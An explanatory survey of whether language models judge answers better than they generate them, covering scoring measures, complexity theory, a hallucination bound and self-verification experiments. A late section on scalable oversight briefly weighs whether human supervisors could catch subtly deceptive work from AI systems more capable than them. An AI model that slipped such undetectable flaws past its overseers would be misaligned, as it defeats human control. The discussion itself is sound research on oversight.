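# The gap between generating correct answers and recognizing them in language models

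## What it means to produce, recognise and correct an answer

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A person can ask it to produce an answer ("What is the capital of France?") or to judge whether a given answer is right ("Is Paris the capital of France?"). Researchers call the first task generation and the second verification. A generation-verification gap is any difference in how well a model does the two tasks.

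A model can get one of these questions right and the other wrong, even though both depend on the same fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) describe how each task can fail. Generation fails when the model answers "London", and verification fails when the model rejects Paris or accepts London. Each of these failures can occur without the others. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False".

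The opposite case, a model that recognises good answers it seldom produces, has attracted more interest because it would be useful. A user could draw many answers and keep the ones the model judges good, and a developer could train the model on them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes most earlier "self-improvement" methods as a loop in which a model generates answers, checks them itself, and is trained on those it keeps. Whether this improves the model depends on how well it checks, which is hard to measure.

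### How a model arrives at an answer or a verdict

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called sampling. Because each draw is random, asking the same question a hundred times can produce several different answers, some right and some wrong. Song and colleagues note that if the software always took the most probable token, each question would have only one answer and a judge would have nothing to choose from.

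Most models do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking how many apples Jane has after eating half of her four. A model writes a line or two of arithmetic and then "2". Graders in this literature usually look only at the "2", so a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct, and a judge that rejects it for its reasoning counts as mistaken.

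A model can give its verdict in several forms. It may write a chain of thought and end with "correct" or "incorrect", or give a mark from 1 to 10. A researcher can also skip the reasoning and measure the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" (or its equivalent) as the next token. Or the model can compare answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Turning a mark or a probability into a verdict requires a threshold, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. When Song and colleagues had one mid-sized model judge the same answers by three of these methods, the correlations between the resulting scores lay between 0.18 and 0.39. A model's measured ability to verify therefore depends on the prompt and on how its reply is read.

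A model's stage of training also matters, because a finding about base models may not hold for models that have been trained further. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, increasingly, to reason at length, and nearly every model the public uses has had this later training. Song and colleagues ran their experiments on base models to keep the effects of later training out of the results. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested both kinds and treated the base and further-trained versions of a model as separate families.

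### Four questions that often run together

When people say that language models can or cannot "check their own work", they could mean at least four different things. Some of these may be true of a model while others are false.

To test whether a model can recognise answers it cannot produce, an experimenter takes questions on which the model does badly and supplies candidate answers from another source, as a user does when asking whether Paris is the capital of France. A careless choice of wrong answers can make any model look like a good judge. Davidson and colleagues remark that "The capital of France is Banana" is far easier to reject than "The capital of France is London".

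Self-verification tests whether a model can detect errors in answers it generated itself. The wrong answers are ones the model gave enough probability to generate, so they almost never include an obviously wrong answer such as "Banana". A model might therefore do well at judging a user's proposed answers but poorly at judging its own.

A model that recognises an error may still be unable to correct it. It may know that London is not the capital of France without knowing that Paris is. A model told to try again may also stumble on the right answer without having found anything wrong with the old one, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A fair score therefore weighs the errors the model corrects against the correct answers it spoils. Researchers call self-correction intrinsic when the model revises its answer without outside information. External feedback includes test runs, search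 results, proof checkers' reports and people's comments, and success with such feedback is weak evidence of what the model can do alone.

Finally, a model acting as judge may show self-preference, which means rating its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Poor error detection alone doesn't prove self-preference, since a judge that accepts 60% of all wrong answers, whoever wrote them, is equally lenient to every model. To test for it, Lu and colleagues compare how each model judges its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of unrelated models. Even with this comparison, an able model's own mistakes may be subtler than other models' mistakes, in which case an unbiased judge would also accept more of them.

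### Scoring the answers

The simplest measure of generation is the pass rate, the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, estimate it from 64 answers to each question, Song and colleagues from 128. A more generous measure is pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single question with pass rate p and independent draws it equals

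1 − (1 − p)^k

and it rises quickly with k. The formula goes wrong, however, if one feeds it an average over many questions. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct model solved an average problem 27% of the time. Ten tries at 27% would give a pass@10 of 96%, but the rates measured problem by problem give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems and extra tries did little for those.

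Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the right answer from the samples. Majority voting avoids this assumption by sampling several answers and submitting the most frequent one. This works when the right answer is the most common, though it can take many samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that if there are two possible answers and a model is right 60% of the time, a vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. When a wrong answer is the most common, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it. On the MATH problems just mentioned, Iyengar reports that voting stayed near 43% while pass@k climbed to 98%. For more than half of the problems, then, the samples included a correct answer that the vote did not select. A judge could help with these problems. When the judge is the model itself, choosing one of its own samples without any other information, the procedure is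 called self-selection.

### Scoring the verdicts

A judge can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, so measuring its performance takes two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A judge that guesses at random, or always gives the same verdict, scores 50%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute because if 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate even though it catches no wrong answers.

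How often a judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones depends partly on what it is judging. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept correct answers more often when the problem is easy and miss more errors when a stronger model wrote the answers. On mathematics problems, one judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

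Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after a judge filters them minus their accuracy before. This measures how much a user gains from the judge. In their example, the model must work out how much Weng earned for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. It gives five answers, of which three are right ($10) and two are wrong ($6 and $8). The judge accepts two of the right answers and, by mistake, the $8 one. Accuracy rises from 60% (three in five) to 66.7% (two in three), so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

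The "gap" here is the accuracy gained by filtering the generator's answers through the judge, which is 6.7 points in this example. It is different from the judge's accuracy minus the generator's, which is zero here because three of the judge's five verdicts are right, matching the generator's 60%. Zhou and colleagues call the gain "verification gain", a less misleading name. Song and colleagues also use a relative version, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement (here 6.7 out of 40 points, or about 17%), since a generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point.

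The link between the two error rates and the gain takes a few lines of algebra. Take a single question on which a share p of the answers is correct. The judge accepts a share p·TPR of all answers that are correct, and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) that are wrong. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR))

Filtering helps if this exceeds p. Multiply both sides by the denominator, divide by p, and the condition becomes TPR > p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR). Move p·TPR to the left and divide by 1 − p, and what remains is TPR > 1 − TNR, or

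TPR + TNR > 1

As long as some answers are right and some are wrong, whether filtering helps does not depend on the pass rate. Filtering helps exactly when the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, meaning its balanced accuracy on that question is above 50%. The babysitting judge has a TPR of 2/3 and a TNR of 1/2, so its balanced accuracy is about 58%, just above the threshold.

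How much it helps does depend on p. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of correct answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones.

| Correct before filtering | Accepted by the judge | Correct among the accepted | Both correct and accepted, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 54% | 26% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% | 58% | 35% |
| 80% | 66% | 85% | 56% |
| 95% | 69% | 96% | 66.5% |

The gain is largest when the share of correct answers is moderate, and shrinks as that share approaches zero or 100%. Even a much better judge accepts mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, but only one answer in twenty is correct, then about a third of the answers it accepts are correct, because there are so many more wrong answers to begin with.

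The last column of the table shows that every row has fewer correct answers after filtering, since a filter can only discard answers. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, filtering raised accuracy among the answers given from 56.3% to 87.6%. But the system then answered only 35% of attempts, so correct answers fell to about 31% of all attempts. A user who prefers no answer to a wrong one may be better off with the filter, but the system has not solved any more problems.

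A system can recover the loss by drawing again until the judge accepts an answer. For a single question, Iyengar gives the chance of submitting a correct answer within N tries as the accuracy of accepted answers multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the share of answers that the judge accepts. In the table's 20% row, one try yields a correct answer 14% of the time, which is worse than using no judge. Two tries yield about 20%, the same as using no judge, and further tries approach 26%, the accuracy of accepted answers, which more sampling cannot raise. Iyengar also measured the loss on a single try using a benchmark of software repairs. Filtering one attempt per task lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them.

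Studies also differ in how they handle questions for which a judge rejects every answer. Zhou and colleagues pick one of the unfiltered answers at random, whereas Iyengar counts the question as a failure. The same verdicts can therefore produce a gain under one rule and a loss under the other.

### Two traps in comparing the numbers

Suppose a model names the right capital 60% of the time and judges proposed capitals correctly 75% of the time. These percentages don't show that it verifies better than it generates, because someone guessing with no knowledge of geography would get half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones. A test that shows the model only its own answers and counts how often it approves can be even more misleading. Li and colleagues point out that a model that always says "correct" would get a perfect score on such a test. They instead had the model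 produce deliberately wrong answers as well as right ones, or offered it two options in random order, so that blanket approval scores 50%.

Whether a model appears better at generating or verifying answers can depend on how verification scores are corrected for chance. For the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, Davidson and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT 5.4, at a low reasoning setting, produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy at verification is therefore 84%, which is 34 points above its generation accuracy. Their correction subtracts the best score possible from giving every answer the same verdict, here 50 points, which leaves verification at 34, below generation's 50. But a perfect judge would score only 50 on that scale. Rescaling so that a perfect judge scores 100 raises verification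 to 68, above generation again. Because the ranking depends on the choice of scale, the gain from filtering, which compares the accuracy of answers with and without filtering, is usually the safer measure.

A model's probabilities for producing an answer and for approving it are also hard to compare. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) treats a single model as both generator and validator, and observes that the generator has to model competition among correct responses. When asked to name a French city, the model must divide its probability among Paris, Lyon, Lille and the rest. As a validator, it can give each of them a confident yes. A perfectly consistent model should therefore have a low probability of producing "Lille" and a high probability of approving it.

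Averages over questions can also mislead. A model might get every answer to an easy question right and every answer to a hard one wrong. A judge that accepts all the answers to the easy question and rejects all the answers to the hard one would then have a TPR and TNR of 100%. But it wouldn't help in choosing among the answers to either question, because it only separates the easy question from the hard one.

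In a milder version from Taubenfeld and colleagues, 95% of answers to the easy questions and 5% of answers to the hard ones are right, so both sets contain right and wrong answers to choose between. The same judge accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its TPR and TNR are both 95% overall. But its TPR is 1 and its TNR is 0 on the easy questions, and its TPR is 0 and its TNR is 1 on the hard ones. Both pairs sum to 1, so by the condition derived above the judge gives no gain on either set. It rejects even the few right answers to hard questions, which are the ones a user would most like to find. It can still warn users about questions on which the model is unreliable.

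This problem can affect published measures. Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as the proportion of accepted solutions across a dataset that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy. Pooling the answers to the two extreme questions in this way raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points. Zhou and colleagues instead filter each question separately and use an unfiltered answer when the judge rejects them all. Their method gives a gain of zero on the same two questions.

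Taubenfeld and colleagues propose a direct test, within-question discrimination, which counts how often a model gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. Over nine models and four sets of questions, asking a model for a bare 0 or 1 gave the best-calibrated confidence, meaning that the stated confidence most closely matched the actual frequency of correct answers. But it put the right answer higher in only 52% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Reading off the probability of a "true" verdict was less well calibrated but reached 62%. Restricting the comparison in this way can make less difference. For a judge of software repairs, Iyengar found that a similar score fell only from 0.79 to 0.75 when the comparison stayed within a single task.

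### Facts, computations and matters of taste

Even with sound measures, the reason for a gap may differ between kinds of task. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A factual gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it, as when someone cannot remember a name but can pick it out of a list. Checking a fact has no obvious shortcut, because confirming that Paris is the capital of France takes the same knowledge as naming it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a verdict is a choice among very few tokens, while an answer is a sequence drawn from the whole vocabulary, with a chance of error at every step. Factual gaps are convenient to study, since an experimenter can measure the outcome objectively and trace it to particular sentences in the training data.

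A computational gap arises where finding a solution takes more work than checking one. Filling in a large sudoku may take a long search, while checking a completed grid takes one pass through its rows, columns and boxes. Graders can score such tasks as cleanly as factual ones, but a model's skill at them seems to draw on widely scattered training examples, so its source is hard to trace. Many tasks combine factual recall with computation. A physics problem may require recalling a constant and then doing a calculation, and a model can fail to check either part. Davidson and colleagues confine their own experiments to facts that need no intermediate step, to keep recall separate from computation.

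An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising good writing and being able to produce it. A reader can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him, and language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's text to their own but can't match it. True positive and true negative rates require each answer to be labelled right or wrong, and poems have no such labels. Researchers have to use a substitute, usually the opinions of people or other models, so the judge's score is only as good as those opinions.

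## Theoretical reasons why checking might be easier than producing

Long before language models existed, computer scientists compared how hard it is to find a solution with how hard it is to check one. Their results are the usual reason for expecting models to judge answers better than they produce them. A separate statistical argument concerns what a model must already have learned if it produces mostly correct answers.

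### Solutions that are quick to check

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of factoring large numbers, because internet security depends on how hard it is. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them.

Factoring belongs to a class of problems called NP. Roughly, a problem is in NP if a program can check any proposed solution in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. In satisfiability, the standard example, the task is to set each variable in a logical formula, such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)", to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible settings, or about 1.3 × 10^30, yet checking any one of them takes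 a single pass through the formula. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is also in NP.

The class P contains the problems that a program can solve, not only check, within such a limit. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, so that some problems with quick checks have no quick method of solution, but nobody has proved it. Satisfiability and generalised sudoku are among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for either would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class, which nobody has shown for factoring.

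This theory concerns the worst case as problems grow without limit. A fast method would have to work on every formula, so P and NP could differ even if most formulas that people care about were easy to solve. The theory does not apply to an ordinary nine-by-nine sudoku, which a laptop can solve in well under a second.

The theory also assumes that the checker carries out each step exactly. A completed sudoku needs 27 small checks, one for each row, column and box, and a model that got 1% of them wrong would make at least one mistake on about 24% of grids. A model that has never learned this procedure can't benefit from it. The argument also gives no reason to expect a gap on questions like the capital of France, which involve no search through combinations.

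### Checks that are harder than the task

The claim that a sudoku puzzle has a solution is easy to check when someone supplies a completed grid. Checking the claim that a puzzle has no solution may require ruling out every way of filling it in, and nobody knows a kind of evidence that would always make this claim quick to check.

In a post called *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objects to the broad claim that checking is easier than producing. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he writes that it shows only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a single word, but no procedure can always determine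 whether an arbitrary program halts. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, since a program still running after a year might stop later or never.

Several replies under Wentworth's post object that the halting example compares one easy case of production with every possible case of checking. Checking that a one-line program halts is as easy as writing it, and a customer who receives an incomprehensible program can ask for one that obviously halts, or for a proof. One commenter gives a cleaner example, in which multiplying two primes produces a number with exactly two prime factors, but recognising such a number seems to require factoring it. If the producer also hands over the two primes, the check becomes easy again, so the difficulty of checking an answer depends partly on what comes with it.

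Another commenter points out that for a yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the evidence provided and solve the problem from scratch. The same holds for any question with a single right answer, such as what the capital of France is. The argument fails when a question has many right answers. For example, a programmer who has written one working program still doesn't know whether somebody else's different program works.

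A single input on which a program misbehaves proves that it has a bug, but proving that it has none takes an argument covering every input. The author of a program can stick to constructions that are easy to reason about, while a checker has to deal with any program it is given. Similarly, it is easy to write harmless HTML, the code that web pages consist of, but hard to be sure that a stranger's HTML is harmless. A commenter notes that many websites avoid this problem by accepting only a restricted format from their users instead of raw HTML.

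Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares how hard tasks are to check with how hard they are to do. Crosswords are much easier to check than to solve, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and with a good set of tests, a programmer can check code without reading it line by line.

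The essay goes on to claim that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which Wei calls "verifier's law". It breaks verifiability into five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
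- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, and not only to pass or fail them.

As evidence, Wei observes that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks, so we can't tell from them how much slower progress on such tasks would be. The answer keys and test suites in these examples are also external feedback, which helps developers train a model but doesn't make it easier for the model to judge its answer unaided.

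### What a good generator must already have learned

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical argument that does not depend on search. It proves that a base model that rarely produces errors can be turned into a good judge. So where no good judge is possible, the model must produce errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides the plausible answers to a question into a set V of |V| valid answers and a set E of |E| errors. It assumes that the training text contains only valid answers. The model's generation error, err, is the probability that it produces an answer in E. In the matching yes-or-no task, Is-It-Valid, a judge sees one answer at a time and decides whether it is valid. Half the time the answer is valid, drawn as often as it occurs in the training text, and half the time it is an error picked at random from E. The judge's error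 rate on this task, err_IIV, is 100% minus its balanced accuracy.

To build the judge, they use the model's own output probabilities. The judge accepts an answer if the model would produce it with probability greater than 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The result is

err ≥ 2·err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. A question about a person's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that the judge would accept.

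The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake.

1. Suppose the judge accepts an error. Each member of E makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so this mistake adds that much to err_IIV. But the judge accepted the answer because the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err.
2. Suppose the judge rejects valid answers that make up a share b of the training text. Valid answers are half of the test, so this adds b/2 to err_IIV. Up to the miscalibration δ, the model must also place a share b of its own output on answers that the judge rejects. Valid answers can account for only |V|/|E| of that share, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − |V|/|E| − δ, consists of errors.
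3. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

For example, suppose a model knows the birthdays of half the people it could be asked about and spreads its guesses evenly over all 365 dates for the rest. The judge makes no mistakes about the people the model knows. For the others, every date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the correct ones. It therefore misjudges a quarter of the test, and its balanced accuracy is 75%. Because δ is zero here, the inequality implies that the model gives a wrong date at least 49.7% of the time. The actual rate is 49.9%.

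Kalai and colleagues conclude that producing valid answers is harder than classifying them. If the two correction terms are small, generation accuracy cannot exceed twice the judge's balanced accuracy, minus one. That limit is the rescaled score from the basketball example, on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 100. A model that produces errors 10% of the time therefore yields a judge that is wrong at most about 5% of the time.

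The conclusion depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this of base models. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the training text. If the model gave the answers above the threshold too much or too little probability in total, scaling their probabilities by a single factor would reduce the penalty, so ordinary training should remove the mismatch. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1 if the training text seldom contains that reply. Later training can bring the mismatch back. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

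The inequality is also useless when there are few wrong answers. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| equals 1, which makes the bound zero or negative. For questions with exactly one right answer among C options, there is a proven replacement that needs no calibration term. It says that err is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest error rate achievable by any judge of this kind. With two options, the model produces errors at least as often as the best such judge misclassifies answers.

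The theorem does not require checking to be easy, however. Kalai and colleagues apply it to a model that has to decrypt messages without the secret key. The model can neither find the right decryption nor recognise it, because without the key a right answer looks the same as a wrong one. Factoring is different, because anyone can check two proposed primes by multiplying them. Arbitrary facts missing from the training data resemble the encrypted message. If nothing in the data indicates a person's birthday, the model has no better basis for checking a date than for producing one.

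The test also uses random errors, which matters for self-verification. For example, a model might give the wrong date, 4 March, for somebody's birthday 90% of the time and the right date 10% of the time. Suppose the judge accepts both dates and rejects the other 363. Only one in 364 of the test's wrong dates is 4 March, so the judge's balanced accuracy is 99.9%. But if the test consists of the model's own answers, the judge accepts all of them, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. The theorem still holds, with δ equal to zero, even though the judge cannot catch the model's only mistake.

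Finally, the judge in Kalai and colleagues' proof classifies an answer by comparing the probability the model assigns to it with a threshold. A model's reply to "Is this answer correct?" is text generated from a different prompt, and the proof doesn't connect that reply to those probabilities. When ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" and then called "7+8=15" false, a judge of this kind might well have accepted the equation. The theorem shows that a good generator contains the information needed for judging, but experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses that information when asked for a verdict.

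### Whether self-checking can add anything

If a model can tell that an answer is wrong, why did it give that answer? The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, makes this puzzle more formal. It states that processing data cannot increase the information the data carries about anything else. A model that judges its own answer without external feedback is only processing what it already had, so it may seem that self-checking cannot help.

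Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model cannot create information in this way but argue that the benefit is computational. The inequality does not account for the work needed to extract information. The product of Cook's two primes determines both of them, so a person who factors it gains no information in the technical sense, but can now do something they could not do before.

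Language models face a similar difficulty because they write one token at a time. Suppose a model starts its answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After "B" it continues in one particular way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Always taking the most probable next token leads to a 6% answer beginning with "A", even though the most probable answer begins with "B". The model could easily recognise that answer by its score, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. But Huang and colleagues show that finding the most probable answer is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem in NP.

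Sampling several answers avoids the difficulty when the favoured answer is reasonably common. In the example, a single draw produces it 36% of the time, but ten draws include it 98.8% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring draw then selects it. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it scores most highly. The score can be the answer's probability, the model's own judgement of the answer, or the number of samples that agree, in which case sharpening amounts to majority voting. A developer can also train the model on the selected answers so that it produces them on the first try.

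The number of samples needed depends on coverage, which is how much probability the model already gives to the favoured answer. If that probability is one in a thousand, it takes about a thousand samples to see the answer once. In the worst case, any method that relies on sampling and scoring provably needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of this probability. Methods that deliberately explore unlikely answers can do better, but only if the set of possible models has enough structure to guide the exploration.

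A model may not give the answer it rates most probable, because it chooses the opening words before comparing complete answers. The most probable answer is not necessarily right, so Huang and colleagues tested whether selecting it improves accuracy. They drew up to 50 answers from each of several models and kept the most probable one. This beat a single random draw on every combination of model and task. It beat always taking the most probable next token less consistently, though each model improved on at least one task and each task improved for at least one model. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide or because the most probable answers were short ones that left out the reasoning.

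Huang and colleagues also trained two models on the selected answers. The largest improvement in accuracy was 19%, for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, and the smallest was 2%, for the same model on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because they chose combinations of model and dataset on which selection had already worked well and reported the best result reached during training.

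The computational reply therefore refutes the claim that self-checking can never help, but it covers only some cases. When an answer is a single token, taking the most probable token already gives the most probable answer, so scoring by probability cannot improve on it. When the most probable answer is wrong, as with 4 March, sharpening makes the model give that answer more often. Picking the most probable answer also does not require detecting an error, so success at it is weak evidence that a model can criticise its own work.

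A similar puzzle arises when models learn from people's preferences. Developers often collect judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Training the language model directly on the judgements would be simpler. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that going through a reward model can only lose information, yet the two-stage method gives the strongest results.

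One paper compares several explanations for why reinforcement learning helps and finds most support for one that relies on a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is simpler than producing it. When this gap exists, the data are enough to learn a fairly simple judge. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the generators that are best according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible generators. This supports the idea that an easily learned check can guide a harder search. But the judge is a model trained on human preferences, so the result doesn't show that a language model can check itself without such help.

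### Supervising models that are better than their supervisors

Some plans for keeping advanced AI under human control also rest on the idea that judging is easier than producing. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), lists "Evaluation is easier than generation" among five reasons for optimism in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He calls it a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. If he is right, people could have AI systems do much of that research and concentrate on judging the results.

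The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why it matters for training that checking is easier than producing. Developers can currently pay people to judge a model's answers, but eventually the tasks will be too hard for them. One response is scalable oversight, which means training AI systems to help with the supervision. The human acts as the judge because that is the easier role, and an AI assistant makes it easier still. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in so much code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can much more easily decide whether it is real.

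Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's own signature. He argues that the principle needs to hold only for the tasks people care about, and claims that it does for academic research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he says more cautiously that it is true "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

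In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one participant argues that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, as with fraud, not a guarantee. The same participant adds that a correct claim about a security flaw is easy to confirm, even when the flaw was very hard to find. Another objects that people also need to know when no flaws remain, and that fixing reported problems one by one never shows this.

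The defender and a sceptic also disagree about deception. The sceptic expects some flaws to fool the judge even after someone points them out, and argues that the lack of known examples proves little because people would mostly fail to notice such cases. The defender proposes studying cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who claims that a program is vulnerable can settle the matter by attacking it, even if nobody can follow their reasoning. The defender also looked at entries to a contest for malicious code that seems innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. This is some evidence for the optimistic view, but humans wrote those entries, and the worry is about systems more capable than their judges.

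The disagreement matters beyond software. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, comes from Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate a lot of work. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, which would make them better candidates for automation.

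Leike's premise is about a human supervisor judging a model's work, whereas in self-verification the model judges its own. A human supervisor knows things that the model may not, can take days over a decision, and can run the code or consult other people. A model checking itself has none of these advantages unless someone supplies external feedback, and a false belief that led to its answer may also affect its verdict. But the model has all the knowledge that went into the answer, while the supervisor may not be able to understand the answer. Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges miss more errors when a stronger model wrote the answers is therefore a greater worry for Leike's plan than for self-verification. A model could be good at detecting its own mistakes even if its supervisors could not tell whether it was right, or it could overlook mistakes that a person with a test suite would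 find quickly.

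## Tests that ask the same question in both forms

An experimenter can test whether a model uses its knowledge when judging answers by giving it the same questions twice, once to answer and once with a proposed answer to judge. The two scores may not be comparable even though the questions are the same, because which score is higher can depend on which proposed answers the experimenter shows the model and what counts as success in each form.

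### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind at Anthropic, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used four base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The model first answered a question, such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" A second prompt repeated the question, labeled the model's answer "Proposed Answer", and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. The researchers then measured the probability that the model assigned to "(A)", which they call P(True).

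The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems and short computer programs. Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This difference in accuracy grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that models improve faster at judging their answers than at producing them.

A growing difference is weak evidence for that conclusion. In the earlier table, a judge with fixed error rates adds 2 points when 5% of the answers are correct and 8 points when half are. On several tasks the smallest models got almost every question wrong, so the larger models had more to gain even from an equally good judge. Kadavath and colleagues also measured how well P(True) separates correct answers from wrong ones. This is a better test of judgement, and it also improved with the size of the judging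 model. But the measure pools answers to different questions, so a model can do well on it by recognising which questions are easy.

The models were worse at judging their own answers than answers that people had written. When the largest model was shown either the correct option from an existing test or a randomly chosen wrong one, its P(True) closely matched how often the option was right. For its own answers, P(True) was usually near 50%, and on arithmetic it was above 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong. Adding twenty examples with correct verdicts to the prompt mostly fixed the calibration, but helped the model less with separating right answers from wrong ones.

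Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers tend to be borderline cases for it, while answers from other sources are easier to classify as right or wrong. They also had models of different sizes judge each other's answers, and models of every size found the smaller models' answers easier to judge. Zhou and colleagues later found the same pattern in newer models.

Showing the model several of its own answers improved its verdicts. The researchers drew five answers to a question, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and asked whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the model has to judge "James Monroe" after seeing the list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The list shows the model some rival answers and the fact that Jefferson came up twice, which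 is the information a majority vote uses. The experiment doesn't show which of these helped. The improvement was large on short answers but smaller on programs and worked solutions, perhaps because long solutions seldom match word for word, so the model can't easily see that they agree.

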